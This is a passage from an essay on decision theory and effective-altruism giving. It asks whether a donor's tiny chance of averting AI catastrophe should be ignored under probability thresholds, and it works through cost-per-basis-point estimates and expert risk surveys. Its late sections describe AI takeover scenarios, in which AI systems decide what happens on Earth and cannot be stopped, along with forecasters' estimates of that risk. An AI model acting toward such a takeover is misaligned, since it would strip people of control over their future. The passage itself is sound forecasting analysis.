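Nicolaus Bernoulli explained his doubts about exact cutoffs in a 1728 letter to Cramer, which Neugebauer reproduces. He wrote that a probability of 1/100 should not count as nothing if a probability of 1/99 counts as something. Shivani would face the same difficulty under baseline state discounting if her threshold were exactly 1 in 10 billion. A gift of $10,000 would just reach the threshold and be worth 1,200 lives, while a gift of $9,999 would be worth nothing.

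Baseline tail discounting removes this jump, because it counts only the part of the probability that exceeds the threshold. Another problem remains, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas. No threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and only those. Suppose the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and value has no upper limit. Then a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a sufficiently large prize is better than any sure good. Someone who finds fanaticism absurd will hardly think this gamble is much more reasonable than one with a slightly smaller chance of winning.

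A very low threshold may give little protection, as Bostrom's mugger example shows. Pascal's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion is a fifth of Monton's threshold, so if he had found the mugger ten times more credible, he would have had to count the promise and might have lost his wallet. Few people could confidently say whether a strange story has a probability of 1 in 1 quadrillion or 1 in 10 quadrillion. This illustrates Stefánsson and Lundgren's dilemma, since Monton's threshold is hard to use and a higher one would exclude risks that people should take seriously.

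Yoaav Isaacs objects that ignored risks can add up. He shows that Smith's principle, together with another that Smith accepts, will sometimes lead a person to take arbitrarily much risk for arbitrarily little reward. For example, someone with Buffon's threshold would accept one cent to run a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, since they would treat the risk as zero. Twenty thousand such bargains would pay $200 and carry a 63% chance of death. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton both reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. With a very low threshold, ignored risks also add up to little in practice. Even if a person ran a risk just under Monton's threshold every second for 80 years, the total risk would be only about 1 in 800,000.

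A different reply is that "tiny" is vague, so there need not be an exact threshold. The philosopher Martin Peterson compares it with "small city". Adding one resident never turns a small city into a big one, though adding enough eventually does. *In Defense of Timidity* builds on this comparison to propose a range instead of a single number. In its main illustration, probabilities above 1 in 1 billion always count and those below 1 in 1 quadrillion never do. The threshold is normally 1 in 1 trillion, but it can move within that range depending on context, just as a six-foot man counts as tall in the general population but short among professional basketball players.

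One reason to move the threshold is that two prospects with similar payoffs and nearly equal probabilities should be treated the same, even if they fall on opposite sides of it. Another is that a prospect slightly too improbable to count has a much higher expected value than the alternative that does count. This second adjustment brings back some of what the threshold was supposed to prevent, because a large payoff becomes a reason to count a tiny chance. *In Defense of Timidity* cites an estimate that a $4,000 gift has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing human extinction in a pandemic. That is below the normal threshold but inside the range within which the threshold can move. If the future may contain 10²⁴ lives, the gift saves 8 billion lives in expectation, compared with one life from $4,000 of bednets. Below 1 in 1 quadrillion, no payoff is large enough to make the chance count,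 so the range still has a sharp lower limit.

Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the threshold vary with context does not solve the problem. Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for telling cases like the shuffled pack of cards from Pascal's mugging. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure, including one that varies the threshold, leads either to judgements as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to cyclical preferences.

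### What else would the threshold erase?

None of these arguments establishes a single threshold, but Shivani can still test a proposed one by applying it to decisions unrelated to AI, such as gifts to prevent malaria. If saving a life costs $4,000, a $10 gift has about a 1 in 400 chance of saving someone. The chance falls below Buffon's threshold only if the gift is smaller than 40 cents, or 45 cents if saving a life costs $4,500. Almost every real donation to bednets therefore has a chance of saving a life that is above even the highest threshold in the table.

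Other ordinary decisions involve probabilities that fall below some of the thresholds. The table below applies the four thresholds to six possibilities. The daily road risk is the 1977 annual figure of 1 in 4,000 divided by 365, and the chance of deciding an election is assumed for illustration.

| Possibility | Probability | Buffon, Condorcet and regulators | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 malaria gift saves a life | 1 in 400 | Count | Count |
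| A person dies in a road accident today | 1 in 1.5 million | Ignore | Count |
| A ticket wins a lottery with six numbers out of 49 | 1 in 14 million | Ignore | Count |
| One vote decides a large national election | 1 in 60 million | Ignore | Count |
| Shivani's gift averts an AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | Ignore | Count |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore |

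The three higher thresholds lead to the same result in every row. Someone who adopts one of them, and considers each act separately, has to ignore the chance of deciding an election and the chance that a seatbelt will save their life today. If Shivani thinks these chances should count, she has a reason to reject all three thresholds, whatever she thinks of AI safety. If she also wants to ignore the mugger, her threshold must lie between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. That range spans more than eight orders of magnitude and includes the probability for her own gift, so she cannot determine from her judgements about voting and mugging whether to count it.

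The range is wide enough that donors can easily choose a threshold that gives the result they want. A donor who already prefers bednets can adopt 1 in 1 billion, and one who prefers AI safety can adopt 1 in 100 billion. Both thresholds keep votes and exclude muggers. But a threshold chosen for its effect on AI safety gives the donor no independent reason for the decision. Even *In Defense of Timidity* assumes, for simplicity, that an individual's gifts to long-term causes fall below the threshold, although Shivani's 1 in 10 billion is a hundred times higher than the paper's illustrative threshold of 1 in 1 trillion.

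It would be safer for Shivani to write down her threshold before she looks at estimates of d, and to keep it when she considers other causes. Nicolaus Bernoulli's uncle James wanted courts to do something similar. In a book published in 1713, which Neugebauer quotes, he suggested that magistrates should decide how much certainty was enough for a judgement, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1,000. A judge bound by a fixed standard could not adjust it to favour one side.

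## Estimating the chance that one donor or researcher makes the difference

Once Shivani has written down a threshold, she needs an estimate of d, her chance of averting a catastrophe, to compare with it. No experiment could measure this, because it would need several copies of the world, some with her gift and some without. She can still build an estimate from four numbers that are easier to think about:

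d = p × r × s × c

- p is the probability of catastrophe.
- r is the relative reduction, the fraction of p that a whole programme of work would remove.
- s is one contributor's share of that programme.
- c is the part of the contribution that would not have happened anyway. If another donor would have given the same money, or an equally good researcher would have taken the same job, c is zero.

The figure of 1 in 10 billion used so far follows from the estimates of Greaves and MacAskill, who put p at 1 in 1,000 and think $1 billion would remove 1% of it. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. They make no deduction for money that others would have given, so c is 1:

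d = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 1 = 1 in 10 billion

If another donor would otherwise have covered 70% of her gift, c would be 0.3 and d would fall to 1 in 33 billion.

The value of p draws on surveys of AI researchers, but the 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement, and they write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective AI safety work is. They also consider much lower figures, in which p is 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion removes only one hundred-thousandth of it. Shivani's d would then be 1 in 1 quadrillion. They think it unreasonable to combine figures this low with a low estimate of the number of future people, though they admit that others disagree. Even this d is about twice Monton's threshold, so someone who follows Monton would still count it.

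Kosonen applies the same method to two other causes.

| Cause | p, this century | r | Cost of the programme | s, for $10,000 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | $250 billion | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 55 trillion |
| Asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | $1.2 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 36,000 trillion |

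She rounds the last two results to 1 in 50 trillion and 1 in 33,000 trillion. A gift to pandemic prevention is about 5,500 times less likely to make the difference than one to AI safety. The lower probability of catastrophe accounts for a factor of only 22, and the remaining factor of 250 comes from the cost of the programme, which would strengthen healthcare systems in general rather than target the worst pandemics. The asteroid estimate has the best evidence for its inputs and the smallest d of the three. Astronomers have already found almost all the asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, so the chance that a gift towards finding the rest makes the difference is below even Monton's threshold.

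### The price of a basis point

Instead of estimating p and r separately, Shivani could ask how much risk the whole field has removed and what that cost. The forecaster Nuño Sempere did this for SoGive, a charity research organisation. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published the work in July 2026, a few years after writing it. He gives the result as the price of one basis point, an absolute reduction in risk of 1 in 10,000. It depends on four ranges:

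- The AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
- The community has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- The average member has worked in the field for three to seven years.

For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion. If they reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points, each basis point would cost $50 million. Sempere combines the full ranges and gets between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million.

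For a $10,000 gift, d is 1 divided by the dollar price of a basis point, because a basis point is 1 in 10,000. If a basis point costs $50 million, the gift has a 1 in 50 million chance of making the difference. Sempere's range therefore puts Shivani's d between 1 in 1.25 billion (8 in 10 billion) and 1 in 1.8 million (about 6 in 10 million). Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies a price of $10 billion per basis point, eight times the top of Sempere's range.

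A donor would have to spend between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion to reach Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, or one basis point. The regulators' threshold of 1 in 1 million would cost a hundredth of that, between $18,000 and $12.5 million. Shivani could reach it by nearly doubling her gift if the lowest estimate is right, but she would need millions of dollars if the highest is.

If Shivani doesn't know the price, she should average d over the possible prices rather than use the median price. Suppose she thinks d is equally likely to be 1 in 2 million or 1 in 1 billion. Her overall chance of making the difference is the average of the two, about 1 in 4 million, and almost all of it comes from the optimistic case. In Sempere's model, $1 million buys a median of 0.037 basis points but an average of 0.136. The average gives Shivani a d of about 1 in 7.4 million, compared with 1 in 27 million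 at the median.

The most important input, how much risk the community has removed, is a guess. Sempere set the lower limit at 0.01 percentage points because he thought the community's effect was "not completely insignificant", and the upper limit at 2 because he was sure the true figure was below 5. In an editor's note, SoGive questions all four ranges. It suggests that the community may have removed more risk, may be smaller, and may have much shorter average careers, all of which would lower the cost of each basis point of risk reduction. But each person may also cost more, which would raise it.

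Some published figures measure the value of reducing risk, though they can be mistaken for its cost. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk removed. According to Sempere, this was roughly the most it should pay before global health became a better use of the money. He compares it with his headphones, which are worth at least $6,000 to him but cost less than $500. Shivani needs to know the cost to work out how much risk her money removes.

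Sempere also quotes the default settings of a model from the research group Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But if the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it is 60 basis points, and the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

To check very high estimates of the cost of reducing risk, Sempere imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. His median estimate of its cost is about $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. He regards anything more expensive as "a sign you might be Pascal mugged or grossly inefficient". Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $10 billion is above that threshold, but they meant it as a cautious limit.

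Shivani will not find many other estimates to compare. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, an online discussion of why AI safety has no public charity evaluator, says the big funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

### One more researcher

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the value of one additional early-career AI safety researcher. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and starting a business to earn money for charity, tried to make every assumption modest.

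The model sets p at 0.75% and assumes that each doubling of the field's total research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. Under the model's forecast, a student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before human-level AI ends their career. New researchers also produce less than established ones. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of the staff produced 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem therefore counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of a researcher-year and each later year as 0.7, for a total of about 1.7 out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. Hazem also assumes that 30% of this work would not have happened otherwise, and calls that a judgement call.

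If the 5% reduction is spread evenly over the next 15,000 researcher-years, the result is:

d = 0.0075 × 0.05 × (1.7 ÷ 15,000) × 0.3 ≈ 1 in 78 million

This slightly understates the effect of the next person to join, because the first years of a doubling achieve more than the last. When the field has already done E researcher-years of work, n more researcher-years multiply the risk by 0.95 raised to the power log₂(1 + n/E). For small n, that reduces the risk by a fraction of about 0.074 × n/E, which gives a d of 1 in 53 million. Working backwards from Hazem's final result, which equates the career with $13.6 million of donations, gives about 1 in 26 million. All three figures are broadly similar in size.

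The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. Hazem could not say where the lower number had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% instead would make d about 1 in 2 million.

Sempere's model gives the same student a much higher d. At $100,000 a year, 30% of 1.7 researcher-years costs $51,000, which at his average rate gives a d of about 1 in 1.4 million. Much of the gap comes from the difference in how much risk there was to remove in each model. Sempere allows that the community may already have cut existential risk by 2 percentage points, which is more than the total risk in Hazem's model.

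### A growing field

When Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on risks from advanced AI, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

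The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and that the number of technical researchers has been growing by about 21% a year.

This growth makes each contribution a smaller share of the total. If the work also has diminishing returns, the next $10,000 achieves less than the average $10,000 did. Greaves and MacAskill expect diminishing returns because sensible funders choose the best projects first. Asteroid detection shows how steep the decline can be. They estimate that NASA's original search for dangerous asteroids reduced the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 20 trillion for every $10,000 spent, and that another $10,000 now reduces it by only about 1 in 36,000 trillion, roughly 1,800 times less.

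AI safety is far from that point, but its growth makes the lowest prices in Sempere's range doubtful. At $1.8 million per basis point, the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would remove about 10 percentage points of risk in one year. Even at his average rate, it would remove 2.5 points, more than he thinks the community had achieved in its whole history. A d of 1 in 7.4 million is therefore probably too high for a gift made now.

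Growth weakens Greaves and MacAskill's estimate less. If each doubling of total spending removes 5% of the risk, another $1 billion removes at least 1% until the field has spent about $7.4 billion. Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026 come to $2.4 billion, excluding earlier years and the AI companies' own spending. On that assumption, the 1% could remain reasonable for another year or two. But the 5% is a guess that Hazem took from the low end of a range someone had suggested in an online comment.

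Research does not increase smoothly with funding, either. If an organisation needs another $100,000 to hire someone, a gift of $10,000 may achieve nothing by itself. But if Shivani has no idea how close the organisation is to its target, she has about a 1 in 10 chance of giving the $10,000 that completes it. Her gift would then make the whole hire possible, which is worth ten times her share. This tenfold benefit offsets the 1 in 10 chance, so d stays the same.

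It is harder to know how much of her gift others would have given anyway. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. If Shivani supports a project it was about to fund, she mostly saves it money it may not be able to spend quickly. But it also expects to turn down many good proposals, and small grants can pay for whole projects. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200. Another fund gave away $1 million in July 2026 and supported 33 of its 581 applicants. Shivani could make c close to 1 by choosing a project that everyone else has rejected, but they will have had good reasons for rejecting some of those projects, so r may be lower.

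### Work that makes things worse

These estimates assume that AI safety work makes AI safer. Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is having a positive effect at all. He thinks useless research does harm by distracting people, and that exaggerated claims of progress feed false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Sempere worries that the community drew attention to how powerful AI could become, and that people who cared less about safety then invested in building it.

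Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. If success is more likely, the work's expected effect is positive, but the chance of harm may still be nearly as large as the chance of benefit. In another comment on Hazem's post, Mo Putera describes Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI safety project. These give the project a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 70% chance that the difference is good. Suppose the same 70:30 split applies to Shivani's gift, and that the good and bad effects are equally large. A net reduction in risk of 1 in 10 billion would then combine a 1.75 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe with a 0.75 in 10 billion chance of causing one.

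If Shivani uses baseline state discounting, she has to apply her threshold to both chances. With Buffon's threshold she ignores both, so the danger of backfiring gives her no reason to avoid AI safety. The rule would also favour giving $10,000 to a reckless AI company over doing nothing, if the gift raised the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion and did some small good in the near term.

Larger contributors can face a worse problem. Suppose a foundation with Buffon's threshold considers a programme with a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The programme also has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing each of two catastrophes that differ slightly in severity. If the foundation treats these as separate states, it counts the benefit, ignores both harms and approves a programme that makes catastrophe more likely overall. Tail discounting avoids this mistake as long as the catastrophe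 is probable enough to count, because it depends only on the final probability of each outcome.

Sempere suggests doing only work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He admits that even this could draw attention to AI, though AI may already have so much that a little more hardly matters. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier work did harm and how theirs will be different.

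### Smaller, likelier benefits

AI safety work might also do good that does not depend on averting extinction. Kosonen notes that efforts to reduce existential risk usually have near-term benefits, which might justify them even if their effects on the far future do not.

Preventing extinction would save the 8 billion people alive today. If Shivani's gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so, it saves 0.8 of them in expectation, compared with 2.5 lives from bednets. At Sempere's average rate, it would save more than 1,000. But her gift saves these people only in the unlikely case that it prevents extinction, so a probability threshold that excludes the benefit to future generations also excludes the benefit to people alive today.

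Shivani's chance of making the difference would still be too small if she tried to prevent a smaller but more probable disaster. Suppose AI were certain to cause some disaster short of extinction unless people prevented it, and $1 billion of safety work had a 1% chance of preventing it. Her chance would be 1 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million. That is below the thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and the regulators, because her share of the work is so small.

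Shivani is much more likely to make a difference if the harm comes in many separate accidents. Suppose AI systems would otherwise cause 10,000 fatal accidents, each killing one person, and $1 billion of safety work would prevent 1% of them. That would save 100 lives, so $10,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one. This chance is above every threshold in the previous section, so Shivani could count it. But her gift would save only 0.001 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 2,500 times as many. For AI safety to match bednets by preventing accidents like these, AI would have to be on course to kill 25 million people.

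A gift is also fairly likely to produce some research. At Sempere's figures for annual costs, $10,000 pays for three to seven weeks of a researcher's time. He recommends estimating results such as papers and contacts with policymakers, because they are much easier to observe than averted catastrophes. These estimates help donors compare projects. But if a paper is valuable only because it might help prevent extinction, and the chance of that is below Shivani's threshold, she still gives the paper no value.

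### Who reaches the thresholds

Some contributors have far more influence than Shivani. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and says this money would usually sit unspent without them. A recruiter has reason to stress this, and some of the money would presumably reach good projects later. If the grantmaker is credited with 30% of the $30 million, the same fraction Hazem assumes for a researcher, their work is equivalent to a $9 million gift. The donors who supply the money and the researchers who receive it may be just as necessary to the result, so the values of d for all three overlap and cannot be added together.

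The table shows which thresholds each contributor reaches under baseline state discounting. The lower estimate of d uses Greaves and MacAskill's price of $10 billion per basis point for donors and the grantmaker, and the even spread of Hazem's 5% for the researcher. The higher estimates use Sempere's average rate, and the donors' gifts are assumed not to replace anyone else's.

| Contributor | Lower d | Thresholds reached | Higher d | Thresholds reached |
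|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivani, giving $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Monton | 1 in 7.4 million | Monton |
| Early-career researcher | 1 in 78 million | Monton | 1 in 1.4 million | Monton |
| Donor giving $1 million | 1 in 100 million | Monton | 1 in 74,000 | Monton, regulators, Condorcet |
| Grantmaker directing $30 million | 1 in 11 million | Monton | 1 in 8,200 | All four |
| Donor giving $100 million | 1 in 1 million | Monton, regulators | 1 in 740 | All four |

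Shivani and the early-career researcher stay below the three higher thresholds on both estimates. Whether the $1 million donor and the grantmaker reach any of those thresholds depends on which estimate is right. Even work that reaches a threshold may lose most of its value, because baseline tail discounting counts only the part of d above the threshold. With Buffon's threshold, the grantmaker's work would keep less than a fifth of its value even on the higher estimate.

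## How much high estimates of AI catastrophe change the answer

Shivani's estimate of 1 in 10 billion assumes that the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is only 1 in 1,000. Many AI researchers think it is far higher, and people accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging often point this out. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, dismisses the accusation because the probabilities of disaster that AI scientists claim are "very far from tiny". *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, so a risk at least that likely should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging.

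Home insurance differs from Shivani's gift because it pays out whenever the house burns down, so the chance that a policy proves useful is the same as the chance of a fire. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her gift would help in only 1 in 10 million of the cases in which AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

### God's coin

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, published by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in April 2026, tells a story in which the danger is high but the offer to prevent it is still a Pascal's mugging. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe.) In the story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that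 the stranger can do this, but the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passer-by complains that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

The stranger is right about the 50%, but that is no reason to hand over the wallet. Handing it over makes a difference only if he is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The probability of both is half of 1 in a bajillion, and even if tails were certain, it would only double to 1 in a bajillion.

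To show that AI safety work is not a mugging, someone therefore has to argue that d is high enough, and Thornley thinks it is. Almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company, and can influence someone who influences someone who influences them. That makes one person's chance much better than 1 in a bajillion, but Thornley gives no figure to compare with a threshold, and a message may be unlikely to get through even a short chain. If each of four people had a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the message would get through 1 time in 10,000, or 1 time in 100 million if the chance at each step were 1 in 100. The person at the end would then have to do something that averts a catastrophe.

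Some readers replied that people who point to the high risk are usually talking about what society should do. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar*, for example, criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing existential risk from AI and asks scientific institutions to take it seriously. A high probability of catastrophe is nearly enough for that purpose, but the argument also needs the premise that if the danger is high, the chance of averting it is high too. This is plausible for the US government but very doubtful for one donor, unless there is a reason to count her gift together with many others.

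### What people estimate

Kosonen describes Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 1,000 as a very conservative reading of an earlier survey, in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. She also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. One question, which set no deadline, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was again 5%. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

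Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the same question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written, so Shivani shouldn't treat their agreement as further evidence.

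The Forecasting Research Institute got lower numbers from a tournament it held between June and October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, and reports that debate between them barely narrowed the gap. It also reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust their 0.38% less, although someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

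The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 with slow progress and a 10% chance with rapid progress, where a catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. These figures don't quite measure Shivani's p, because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, and because the question leaves out the existential catastrophe of an AI taking permanent control without killing many people.

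To combine the two figures, Shivani needs a probability for each scenario. If the scenarios were equally likely, the answer would be 6%. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, the survey behind an earlier report from the panel asked people to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, so its figures aren't the probabilities they seemed to be. Someone can be sure that 30% of a panel will choose the slow scenario without thinking that scenario has a 30% chance of happening.

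Other studies use a still broader definition of catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, which would be a serious disaster but far from an existential one.

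The most alarming recent estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little hope as one person trying to stop the US military.

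In an interview a week later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him to estimate the risk of AI takeover. Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). These are one well-informed person's judgements, and he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He was also talking mainly about what companies should do. He proposed that they stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

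### A hundred times higher

Suppose Shivani raises p from 0.1% to 10% and leaves everything else alone. A billion dollars still removes 1% of the risk, and she still provides one hundred-thousandth of the money:

d = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 1 = 1 in 100 million

Her chance of making the difference, d, is now a hundred times larger. Raising p to its maximum of 1, where a catastrophe is certain without further work, would increase d by only another factor of ten.

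| Source of the estimate | p | Shivani's d |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 2.6 billion |
| Median expert in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | 1 in 330 million |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 1 in 200 million |
| Mean of AI researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | 1 in 62 million |
| Certain catastrophe | 100% | 1 in 10 million |

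Every figure in the last column is below the regulators' threshold of 1 in 1 million, and so below Condorcet's and Buffon's, but above Monton's. If Shivani applies any of these four thresholds to d, she can skip the debate about p, because no answer would change her decision.

The debate matters to a donor whose threshold lies between these extremes. With a threshold of 1 in 1 billion, the gift counts only if p is at least 1%, so she would ignore it if she used the superforecasters' median and count it if she used the experts'. If she finds every researcher in the 2023 survey equally credible, she should use their mean of 16.2% rather than their median, because d rises in proportion to p.

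Larger contributors can also reach a threshold when p is higher. At 10%, the donor who gives $1 million has a 1 in 1 million chance, which just reaches the regulators' threshold. The grantmaker's chance rises to about 1 in 110,000, which also passes Condorcet's threshold. These increases apply only to estimates of d calculated from p. Sempere's price per basis point is already based on an absolute reduction in risk, so raising his figures for a higher p would count the same risk twice.

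### Is a bigger danger as easy to reduce?

All this assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, however large the risk is. The actual share depends on why p is high. If people have neglected obvious precautions, the money might remove more than 1%. If advanced AI is extremely hard to control, or will arrive before new research can help, the money will probably remove less. The student in Hazem's model graduates in 2029, about when Christiano's three years end.

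One alternative is to assume that a given amount of work multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, or (1 − p)/p, so a 10% risk means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the log-odds scale "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one.

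A simple model shows why safety work might behave like this. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research exceeds some required level T. Effort determines the average quality, m, and luck adds random variation that follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. With a suitable unit for quality:

chance of survival = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(T − m))

log-odds of survival = m − T

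More work raises m, and each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds, however hard the problem is. But the effect on the probability of survival depends on where humanity starts. If a contribution adds a small amount δ to the log-odds, then

d ≈ δ × p × (1 − p)

The product of the last two factors is highest when p is 50%, at 0.25. When p is 99%, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Similarly, a programme large enough to double the odds of survival would cut a 50% risk to 33%, but a 99% risk only to 98%.

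The table compares the two assumptions for Shivani's gift, with δ set at about 1 in 10 million so that both start from her original estimate.

| p | d if the money removes a fixed share of the risk | d if it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 111 million |
| 50% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 40 million |
| 90% | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 111 million |
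| 99% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The choice hardly matters for most of the survey estimates, but it matters a great deal to people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed. If the estimated probability of catastrophe is 99.9%, Shivani is in the same position as at the start.

Yudkowsky is one of the pessimists. In a passage quoted in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he places humanity near the bottom of this curve, where doubling the chance of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people think of their work as helping humanity die with dignity, partly because the usual goal no longer motivates them. This doesn't help anyone pass a threshold, because the threshold applies to the change in probability itself, though it may be good advice for a discouraged researcher.

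If Hazem's student removes a fixed share of the risk, their career reaches the regulators' threshold once p is above about 59%. If the career instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, it stays below the threshold whatever p is, because d peaks at about 1 in 2.3 million.

As with uncertain costs, Shivani should average d over the possible values of p. If she accepts the log-odds assumption and thinks p is equally likely to be 50% or 99.9%, her average d is about 1 in 80 million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that p is 50%.

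### When a high estimate is enough

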